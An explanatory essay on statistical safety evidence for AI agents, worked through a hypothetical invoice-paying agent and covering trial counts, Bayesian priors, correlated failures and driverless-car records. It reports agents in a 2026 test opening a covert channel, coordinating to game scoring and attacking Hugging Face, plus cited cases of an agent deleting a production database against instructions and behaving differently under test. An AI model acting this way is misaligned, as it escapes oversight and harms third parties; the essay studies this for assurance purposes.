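# Statistical safety evidence for AI agents whose failures are rare and hard to observe

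## The question, the claim to be supported and the worked example

Statistical safety evidence is evidence about how often a system does harm. To gather it, evaluators run the system on many tasks under known conditions, count the harmful outcomes, and estimate from the count how often such outcomes will occur in later use. Engineers have long gathered such evidence for the software that shuts down nuclear reactors, and more recently for driverless cars. Developers, buyers and regulators must likewise now decide whether an AI agent that has done thousands of tasks without anything going badly wrong is safe enough for work in which a mistake does serious harm.

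*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or messaging other agents. A general-purpose agent can carry out many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment of the field, counts any system built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, so an agent that a company uses for a single office job still qualifies.

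That matters because the older methods were developed for systems with one fixed job. Engineers build a reactor's protection system to a specification. It responds to one kind of event with one action, and operators can reset it afterwards. By contrast, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover what a large AI model can do only after training it, and that its behaviour varies with the wording of its instructions. An agent with a mailbox and access to a bank account can do many things that nobody considered when designing the tests.

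Much of the testing that AI developers do is not meant to produce a failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to find faults, which deliberately uses hard and suspicious cases, from testing to decide whether to accept a system, which draws on the tasks the system will meet in use. Zhao illustrates the difference with a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Repairing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. A system with many known faults can therefore have a lower failure rate than a system with few.

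Some safety engineers doubt that a failure rate is the right thing to measure in software. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that hardware parts fail at random while software fails systematically, so the same design fault produces the same failure whenever its conditions arise. She considers it infeasible to measure the safety of software components through random failures, and adds that doing so would not uncover the design faults anyway. Zhao agrees that software fails systematically but argues that a failure probability is still meaningful, because the assessor does not know which inputs trigger the fault or which inputs will turn up. This seems right, but it ties the rate to a particular stream of work. It also doesn't resolve Khlaaf's point about design faults, since a rate does not show where the fault lies.

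### An agent that pays invoices

In the worked example, a company uses an agent to process its supplier invoices. The agent reads incoming mail, matches each invoice against a purchase order, writes to the supplier about any discrepancy, and releases the payment. It completes 2,000 tasks a day, or 730,000 a year. A failure is an irreversible payment or disclosure that nobody authorised. The company will tolerate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 tasks, or about seven failures a year. The developer updates the underlying model every 60 days.

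All of these figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not data from a real company. Finance is still a small field for agents. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls (single uses of a tool) made through its public interface, and no other business use accounted for more than a few percent.

Written out, the claim that the company would like its test results to support runs as follows:

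> Version 7 of the agent ends at most 1 task in 100,000 with an unauthorised, irreversible payment or disclosure. This limit applies when the agent works for existing suppliers, with the listed tools and permissions and the current mix of tasks. The test results support this claim at 95% confidence.

Zhao gives a claim with the same structure for a customer-support model that answers billing questions. The operator accepts a specified version only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a severe failure in one conversation about a disputed bill is below 2.5%. This threshold is also hypothetical, and it is 2,500 times the invoice company's, but the customer-support model cannot act on accounts, whereas the invoice agent moves money.

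### What counts as a failure

The company has to define failure before testing starts. Otherwise whoever reads the results can argue the awkward cases away one at a time. If the agent pays an invoice twice and the supplier returns the money, people could disagree about whether the payment was irreversible. If a clerk with 80 approvals to get through clicks "yes" on a fraudulent one, they could disagree about whether somebody authorised it. If the agent orders an improper payment and the bank happens to block it, that is not a failure under the definition above, but the company should still record it. Zhao's test of a good definition is whether independent assessors would interpret the same outcomes in the same way.

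The definition also leaves out most of what people ordinarily call failing. An agent that misreads due dates and pays a tenth of its invoices late is a poor agent, but its failure rate as the claim defines it may be zero. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates reliability from safety because a system can fail often without ever doing serious harm, and a system whose frequent failures are harmless can still, on rare occasions, cause a catastrophe. An agent that passes every invoice to a clerk never makes an unauthorised payment, so it would pass the safety test without finishing any of the work. The company therefore needs a second requirement, on how much of the work the agent finishes.

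Severity is harder to handle. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recall that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions. Few people would consider these equally serious. The same researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score for agents because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. A plain count of failures has a similar defect on a smaller scale, since it treats an unauthorised payment of $300 the same as one of $3 million. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), on the validation of agents, recommends reporting a severity-weighted rate beside the plain one, together with a separate count of the most serious events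 under a rule of zero tolerance. Because no number of trials can establish a rate of zero, that rule can only govern what the company does after such an event, such as switching the agent off.

### Tasks, actions or hours

Collections of incidents can't give a failure rate because they don't record how many tasks agents attempted in total. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathers public reports of agents going wrong. Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted as an agent, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. That percentage describes only the incidents that people reported and the researchers collected. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident over the same period, and Kumar and colleagues rule out using the registry to estimate failure rates.

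Testing supplies the denominator, but somebody must choose its unit. Suppose that the invoice agent takes 25 actions in an average task, such as opening a file or sending a message, and runs round the clock. The same seven failures a year then look like this:

| Unit of exposure | Exposure in a year | Limit that allows 7.3 failures a year | Failures a year if the claim read "1 in 100,000" of this unit |
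|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 730,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 7.3 |
| Action | 18,250,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 182.5 |
| Hour of operation | 8,760 | 1 in 1,200 | 0.09 |

A vendor who advertises "one failure in 100,000 actions" is offering an agent with 25 times the failure rate the company wants, though the claim sounds the same as the company's target. Rates per hour also mislead, because doubling the agent's workload doubles the failures per hour without changing the failure rate per task.

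In its study, Anthropic had to use individual tool calls as the unit because it could not link separate requests on the public interface into whole sessions. It found that only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, and noted that counting this way over-represents deployments with long chains of calls. A repetitive coding job with hundreds of file edits adds hundreds of harmless calls to the denominator, while a sales agent that sends one email with serious consequences adds only one. The 0.8% fairly describes agent activity, but nobody can convert it into the share of tasks that contain an irreversible step.

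In the invoice example, a trial is one task, from instruction to end. Zhao warns that a task's boundaries need defining, including what happens to abandoned tasks and what the system carries over from one task to the next. A disputed invoice may take three weeks and a dozen emails, but it should probably count as one trial. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also count whole tasks, since the steps inside a task depend on each other, but their calculations assume that each task starts in a fresh session. They note that agents whose memory or tools link one task to the next violate this assumption. If the invoice agent keeps notes on suppliers, one wrong note can spoil 50 payments, which are then hardly separate pieces of evidence.

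Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also distinguish the chance that the next task fails from the chance that a whole run of future tasks goes by without a failure, a difference buyers can easily miss. If tasks are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At exactly the tolerable rate, the invoice agent has a 98% chance of getting through a day without a failure, a 30% chance of getting through the 60 days between updates, and less than one chance in a thousand of getting through a year. A buyer who is told the agent is "99.999% safe" should therefore still expect at least one failure within a year.

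### The operating domain and the task mix

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) defines the operational design domain, a term from automated driving, as the conditions under which a system should function safely. Khlaaf wants to extend the idea to AI systems in general. She argues that without stated limits, evaluating the risk of a general-purpose model is "intractable" because it has too many possible applications, and therefore too many risks. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular design against particular requirements, rather than a "generic" vehicle. She proposes assessing risk separately for each intended use.

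The invoice agent's operating domain might cover payments of up to $50,000 to existing suppliers, for invoices in English or German, using the accounting system, one mailbox and one bank account. If the agent has paid half a million small English invoices without trouble, that record is no evidence that it would handle a large Portuguese invoice safely.

Inside the domain some tasks are more dangerous than others, so their relative frequency matters. Reliability engineers call this task mix the operational profile. If wᵢ is the share of tasks of kind i and rᵢ the failure rate on that kind, the overall failure rate is

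p = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Say that 99% of the agent's tasks are routine payments, with one failure in a million, and 1% are requests from a supplier to change its bank details, with one failure in 2,000. The overall rate is 0.6 in 100,000, comfortably inside the limit. Now let the requests to change bank details rise to 2% of the work. The agent is the same and every kind of task is as risky as before, but the overall rate is 1.1 in 100,000 and the claim is false. Zhao cites a comparable effect in Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' experiments. The model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, and changing only the assumed proportions of the two substantially changed its inferred reliability. (An even split averages 73%; nine parts of the easier test to one of the harder gives 87%.)

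### A human benchmark or an absolute limit

The company could derive a figure like 1 in 100,000 from the harm it can bear. If an average failure costs $15,000, seven a year cost about $110,000, and the finance director can say whether that is acceptable. Aviation uses absolute limits of this kind. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch a limit for the most capable AI systems, as an illustration only. The risk would be unacceptable if a system's yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths were one in ten million or more.

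The alternative is to compare the agent with people doing the same job. The new United Nations rules for automated driving require the automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to the law firm Bennett Jones in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This benchmark is sensible because the agent replaces somebody, and a company that rejects it for failing an ideal standard may keep a human process that fails more often. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk.

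The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the company's clerks make an unauthorised payment once in 20,000 tasks, or about 36 times a year at the agent's volume. An agent that fails once in 50,000 tasks fails less than half as often as the clerks but still causes 15 failures a year, twice the absolute limit. If the clerks fail only once in 200,000 tasks, an agent that just meets the absolute limit fails twice as often as they do.

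The human benchmark also has to be measured, and few companies know how often their clerks make an unauthorised payment. Finding out requires counting rare events, which is also what makes the agent hard to assess. Lee and colleagues observe that evaluators often compare AI systems with existing human or automated systems that nobody has formally certified. The benchmark can also change over time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers who judge each new system by its added risk over a chosen baseline, and choose different baselines, may let the total risk gradually rise unnoticed. This would happen at the invoice company if each version of the agent only had to roughly match the one before it.

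The deciding reason for an absolute limit here is volume. An agent can take on three times the work overnight, which no accounts department can do. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, it would then cause 22 failures a year while still matching its human benchmark. A company that wants to keep failures to about seven a year therefore has to state the rate and cap the number of tasks. The clerks' record is still useful for checking that the limit is not absurdly strict or lax.

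### From "it passed" to "it is safe to deploy"

The last element of the claim is the confidence, which describes the strength of the evidence, not the agent's behaviour. A statistician uses the number of trials and failures to calculate an upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results. At 95% confidence, the method would put the bound below the true rate in at most 5% of test campaigns. The company accepts the agent if the bound is at or below the tolerable rate.

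*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article on ships, drones and robots by the certification company DNV, favours such a bound over a bare statement that no failures were found, because ordinary testing may miss the conditions in which the most serious failures occur. DNV also stresses that the bound is conditional. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical certificates for what agents can do in several steps, goes further. It says the main risk is that people will misuse the certificates as unconditional safety claims, when they rest on assumptions that audits do not test. For the invoice agent there are five such assumptions: that there were enough trials, that the sample resembled real use, that somebody saw any failures that occurred, that the deployed system is the one tested, and that the tasks stay the same.

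At these rates, the company would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, two and a half times what the agent handles between updates. The trials would also have to be independent. Zhao notes that 2,000 related responses can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials, and an agent that processes one supplier's invoices in a batch produces hundreds of related trials.

More trials do not fix an unrepresentative sample. If the testers wrote tidy invoices, but real suppliers send crooked scans with handwritten corrections, a larger test will estimate the agent's failure rate on tidy invoices more precisely without showing how often it fails on real ones. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

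The assumption that somebody saw the failures is easy to overlook, because a missed failure is recorded as a success. Whatever decides that a trial failed, whether a reviewer, a rule or another model, is a detector with its own error rate. A detector that finds half of the real failures makes a true rate of 1 in 50,000 look like 1 in 100,000. Wrong payments are hard to detect, since one made to a plausible supplier may be noticed only when somebody reconciles the accounts months later.

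It also matters which system passed. Zhao counts the model, its instructions, its filters, the documents it retrieves and the software that routes requests as parts of the tested configuration. The invoice company may control few of these. Lee and colleagues point out that a business often rents its model from another firm, which can change it without notice. According to Bennett Jones, the UN driving rules bar automated driving systems from relying on software that modifies itself by learning in real time, which addresses part of this problem. The invoice company has no such rule, and its evidence is about a version that will be gone within 60 days.

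Even if the agent is frozen, its work can change. The company may take on suppliers in a new country, or merge with a competitor that has different approval rules. Fraudsters may learn which phrases get the agent to alter a supplier's bank details and send more requests that use them. By the earlier arithmetic on the task mix, an extra 1% of such requests is enough to make the claim false.

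## How many trials a low failure rate requires

The figure of about 300,000 failure-free trials comes from (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n independent tasks in a row succeed. The company wants a run so long that an agent failing at exactly the tolerable rate would get through it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p = 1 in 100,000 takes n = 299,572 trials without a failure. When p is small, n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 is almost −3 and ln(1 − p) is almost −p. Conversely, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

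The run takes 150 days, but the developer replaces the model after 60. If a version completes 120,000 tasks in that time without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 3/120,000, or 1 in 40,000, which is two and a half times the tolerable rate.

Raising the confidence level requires far fewer extra trials than lowering the tolerable failure rate. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a system that handles 4,602 demands without failing, which supports a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 at 99% confidence. The invoice company would need about 460,000 tasks for 99% confidence, about 50% more than for 95%. Lowering its tolerable rate to one in a million would take 3 million tasks at 95% confidence.

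A single failure does not have to end the test. The company can instead ask how long a run must be before an agent at the tolerable rate would have at most one failure only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

Allowing one failure takes about 474,000 tasks, or 237 days, and allowing two takes about 630,000 tasks. But before testing starts, the company has to choose how many failures to allow. If it plans for 300,000 tasks without a failure, then extends the test to 474,000 after seeing one, an agent at the tolerable rate gets a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to nearly 8%.

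### Good agents that fail the test

The zero-failure test protects the buyer from bad agents, but it also rejects many good ones. An agent with half the tolerable failure rate has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 tasks, and an agent with a tenth of the tolerable rate still has a 26% chance. To pass 19 times out of 20, an agent would need a failure rate of about 1 in 5.8 million, nearly 60 times better than the tolerable rate.

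Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Only a longer test reduces both. Suppose the company wants an agent with half the tolerable failure rate to pass about four times in five, while one at the tolerable rate still passes only once in 20. The test would then need about 1.94 million tasks and would allow up to 12 failures. At the company's volume, that many tasks would take more than two and a half years, during which the model would be updated about 16 times.

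A developer whose good agent fails the test by bad luck will be tempted to change something and test again. Retesting weakens the evidence unless somebody counts the attempts. If a developer submits ten versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

### The limits that engineers described in 1993

Two papers from 1993 apply this arithmetic to software on which lives depend. Both concern a civil aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives an average time to failure of ten billion hours. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114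 years if they ran 10,000. Even then, a test that stops at the first failure leaves a large risk of accepting an unsafe system or rejecting a safe one.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the need for long testing. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) examined test records from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later repair takes longer to reach and removes less of the remaining risk. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs and estimated that removing the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood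 and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failure. If the invoice company rewrites the agent's instructions after a bad payment, it has to restart its count of clean tasks from zero.

Engineers also hoped to reach very low failure rates by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. The calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli point out that testing cannot establish this. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not show a single joint failure. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were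 far more common than independence would predict. For the same reason, an invoice company that has a second model approve each payment cannot simply multiply the two models' failure rates to find how often both will fail.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean run implies about the future. Let λ be the rate of failure and t₀ the length of the run so far. If the assessor starts out ignorant, in the sense of treating all values of λ as equally likely, then the chance of going a further time t without a failure is

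t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. So if we start with no knowledge of the failure rate, a failure-free run gives only an even chance that another run of the same length will also be failure-free. After 120,000 clean tasks, the invoice company would have an even chance of completing the next 120,000 without a failure, and a 14% chance of completing a full year without one.

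Littlewood and Strigini concede that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they consider an assessor with some prior beliefs about the system. They ask what the assessor must believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. In their most favourable example, the assessor must already have given it a 46% chance, so the test adds only four percentage points.

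These papers do not imply that the invoice company's claim is out of reach. Its limit is equivalent to one failure in 1,200 hours of operation, which falls within Butler and Finelli's range for moderate reliability, from one failure in 1,000 hours to one in ten million. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier paper and complain that readers credited them with a fixed numerical limit that they never proposed. They say that the reliability testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for. The standard for industrial safety systems, IEC 61508, takes a similar position. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

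The final reliability claim for the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was modest enough to test. Bishop and colleagues recount that the software was originally allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000. When experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, a review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Testers later confirmed the weaker figure with high confidence by running the software on realistic demands.

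Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in real use but can process them quickly in testing. A flight computer handles ten inputs a second, so testing it takes as long as flying it. If a system receives one input a day and testers can process each in a tenth of a second, the million-year test takes 16 months. An invoice agent fits this exception reasonably well. With 100 copies running in parallel on simulated accounts, the company could finish 300,000 tasks in a day and a half.

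Someone then has to judge whether the agent failed on each of the 300,000 tasks. At five minutes a task, that takes 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of one person's work. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubts had shifted to the simulation and to whatever judged the outcomes.

### Starting from what the company already believes

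A company usually knows more about its agent than the test results show. Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine that knowledge with the results by starting from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing begins. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that this also changes what "95% confidence" means. In the classical calculation, it means that an agent with an unacceptable failure rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time. In the Bayesian calculation, it means that, given the prior and the results, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is acceptable, which is probably how most buyers understand the term.

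The prior is hard to specify. An engineer may be able to defend the claim "I am 90% sure that this agent fails at most once in a million tasks", but hardly anyone can say how the other 10% of their belief is spread over higher failure rates. An assessor who fills this gap with a convenient curve adds beliefs that nobody holds, and those beliefs can determine the result when a test has produced no failures.

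Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, avoids this by using only the statement that the engineer can defend. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

The company is 90% sure that the invoice agent's failure rate is at most one in a million, and the agent has done 120,000 tasks without a failure. To make the answer as unfavourable as possible, the method places the whole 90% at exactly one in a million, because a clean run is less likely at that rate than at any lower one. It places the remaining 10% just above the tolerable rate of 1 in 100,000, because an agent that is barely unacceptable is more likely to pass the test than a worse one.

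An agent that fails once in a million tasks has an 88.7% chance of completing 120,000 without a failure. For an agent at the tolerable rate the chance is 30.1%. Weighting each by its prior probability gives

(0.9 × 0.887) ÷ (0.9 × 0.887 + 0.1 × 0.301) = 0.798 ÷ 0.828 = 96%

Any other prior that fits the company's statement gives at least 96%. The company would have its 95% confidence after 60 days instead of 150.

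With less initial confidence, the result changes a great deal:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Least confidence in the tolerable rate after 120,000 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 83,000 |
| 50% | 75% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 25% | 571,000 |

A company that starts at 50% needs more testing than the classical calculation requires. Zhao, Robu and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars, where a strong prior cut the required failure-free driving to a quarter of the classical figure and a weak one raised it by about 70%.

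In this worst case, 120,000 clean tasks multiply the odds that the agent is acceptable by about three. A company that starts at 9 to 1 ends at about 26 to 1, and one that starts at even odds ends at about 3 to 1. To reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, the company must be about 87% sure before the first task. Most of that confidence is therefore present before testing, as Littlewood and Strigini found in their million-hour example.

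Prior belief still cannot replace testing. Before any tests, in the worst case, the doubtful 10% falls entirely on agents that fail every time, so the chance that the next task fails could be as high as 10%. Bishop and colleagues use this reasoning to criticise an argument they had met in practice. An assessor who is 99% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 claims only 1 in 1,000 "to be on the safe side", but the worst case consistent with that belief is about 1 in 100. A few thousand tests without a failure rule out the agents that fail very often, and the informal argument starts to become reasonable.

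However many tasks the agent completes without failing, a prior belief that its failure rate is at most one in a million never supports a claim that the rate is at most one in two million. A single failure can also greatly reduce the company's confidence, because the least favourable prior then places the 90% on the lowest failure rates considered possible, which were the least likely to produce a failure. If the company is certain that the failure rate can't be below one in ten million, one failure in 120,000 tasks lowers its confidence from 96% to 23%. If it can't rule out a perfect agent, its guaranteed confidence falls to zero.

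### What could justify the prior

The conclusion depends on whether the company can justify its 90%. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest several ways to support such a figure for driverless cars. One is a separate safety system, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can build without machine learning and check by conventional methods. Others are simulated driving and the history of similar systems that passed similar checks.

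The invoice agent could have something like the separate safety system, with ordinary code that refuses any payment to an account outside an approved list. Engineers could verify that code far more thoroughly than they could verify the model. This would justify a strong belief about payments to strangers, but not about other failures the prior has to cover, such as emailing confidential prices to the wrong supplier.

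A developer's record with earlier versions is hard to use as evidence because each success takes so many tasks to establish. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an assessor who starts out ignorant about a development method and then sees it succeed n times out of n. The probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes and no failures. Here, success means that an earlier version really did fail at most once in a million tasks, and showing that for one version at 95% confidence takes 3 million tasks without a failure. At 120,000 tasks per version, 25 companies as large as this one would have to pool their records for eight versions in a row.

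Even with those records, the company would have to argue that the new version is comparable to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two products are. The company would also have to justify separately any belief that an update is no worse than its predecessor. If the company used a pilot project's results to arrive at 90%, it cannot count the pilot's tasks again among the 120,000.

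For an agent built on a general-purpose model, 90% confidence in a failure rate of at most one per million tasks currently looks hard to defend, unless conventional software blocks most of the ways the agent could fail. Even 50% confidence is a substantial claim. Still, conservative Bayesian inference requires the company to write its belief down, so a regulator can ask what it is based on. An engineer who says "we tested it for two months and we're confident" may be relying on an equally strong prior without stating it.

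### Trials that fail together

The calculations above all assume that trials are independent, but an agent's trials often aren't. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) collects the reasons earlier researchers gave for failures occurring in clusters. Similar inputs tend to follow one another, so a system that receives one input it cannot handle is likely to receive more. A first failure may corrupt the system's internal state. Conditions may also get steadily worse, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. For the invoice agent, a supplier's confusing new template could cause errors across a whole batch of payments.

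Say that the 300,000 trials consist of 3,000 batches of 100, each from one supplier. Statisticians describe the dependence by a within-cluster correlation, which is 0 if the tasks in a batch have nothing to do with each other and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. A value of 0.05 sounds negligible. But for rare failures it means that once one task in a batch has failed, each of the other 99 has about a 5% chance of failing too, instead of 1 in 100,000. A typical failure therefore has about five others for company. Failures that come six at a time give a tester about a sixth as many occasions to notice that something is wrong:

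300,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.05) = 300,000 ÷ 5.95 ≈ 50,000

The clean run provides about as much evidence as 50,000 independent trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 17,000. These figures are at the pessimistic end of the range. If most failures occur alone and a few batches fail completely, the same correlation raises the bound less.

More tasks from the same suppliers hardly help. If the company doubles its test by taking 200 tasks from each supplier, the run is equivalent to about 55,000 trials, compared with about 100,000 if it doubles the number of suppliers instead.

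The company cannot estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because such a run doesn't show whether failures would have come singly or in groups. It could check whether frequent minor errors, such as misread due dates, cluster by supplier. That would give a starting value, but unauthorised payments may not cluster in the same way.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, propose to build the doubt into the calculation. They describe a system by two numbers, its failure rate x and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. When x is small, the chance of n successes in a row is close to

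(1 − (1 − λ)x)ⁿ

If λ equals x, this is the formula for independent trials. If λ is 0.9, a run of 300,000 trials provides about as much evidence as 30,000 independent ones. If λ is 1, the first outcome determines all the others, so a run of any length provides only as much evidence as one trial. An assessor who thinks dependence is unlikely but possible gives it a small prior probability. Salako and Zhao's analysis suggests that leaving this probability out can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

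Their *Possibly Correlated Tests* paper concludes that continued success can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. In a simplified version for the invoice agent, the company is 90% sure, as before, that the agent fails at most once in a million tasks. It assigns 9% to a failure rate just above the tolerable one, and the remaining 1% to an unacceptable agent whose trials are completely dependent, so that one clean task guarantees that all the others in the test will be clean. The company's minimum confidence that the agent is acceptable is 96% after 120,000 clean tasks and 98% after 400,000, but it falls to 82% after 3 million. By then even an agent that fails once in a million tasks should have failed, so complete dependence has become a better explanation of the clean record than it was at first.

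Part of this drop comes from the method's pessimistic assumption that every good agent fails exactly once in a million tasks. The reasoning is still sound, and many people would share it, since they would doubt a test that never finds anything wrong. Salako and Zhao also find cases in which a few failures would give the assessor more confidence than none.

### Seven hundred failures with a shared cause

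An incident in July 2026 shows that agents' behavior can be far from independent. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some of the agents found a way to exchange messages through a service they all used. About 1,200 agents took part, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

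Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they had the same reason to look for a way to fool the scoring. The shared channel let them work on it together. Some agents assigned work to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents' records, METR found that 9 had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The agents may also have had a model in common. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in the investigation, estimates that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and much of the rest seems to have come from an unreleased OpenAI model. These figures are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and some messages were missing.

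The 1,200 agents were not independent trials, because they had selected themselves by finding the channel and what each did depended on what the others had written. Treating them as independent would give a misleadingly precise failure rate of 58%, plus or minus three percentage points. With the channel closed, the number joining such an attack might have been close to zero. As evidence about how often agents do this, the incident is nearer to one failure than to 700, although 700 agents acting together can do much more harm than one.

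Successes can depend on each other in the same way. Copies of an agent usually share a model, instructions and some connected services. If the invoice company speeds up testing by running 100 copies against one simulated accounting system that silently rejects every payment to an unknown account, all 100 will look safe for the same reason.

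## Driverless cars as the best case for evidence from a fixed domain

Driverless cars have probably produced the best statistical safety evidence of any system that relies on machine learning. They do one job on a known set of streets, and one operator's cars have now driven hundreds of millions of miles. In 2016, when that record had barely begun, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the overall rate on American roads. According to Zhao and colleagues, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

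This is the zero-failure calculation from the invoice example, with miles in place of tasks:

n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Showing that a car is slightly better than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock estimate that this would take about 5 billion miles for a car with a death rate 20% below the human rate. Over that distance, human drivers would average 54 deaths and the car 43, a difference barely too large to attribute to chance.

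By June 2026 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but Waymo says it still has too few miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes, and does not report them separately. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. Only a record with no deaths would come close to showing that Waymo is as safe as they are, and one death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

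As a partial substitute, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software driving in them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other vehicle. These were all crashes that human drivers had, so the simulations cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

### Which outcomes have enough data

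Less severe crashes are common enough to count. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

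The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

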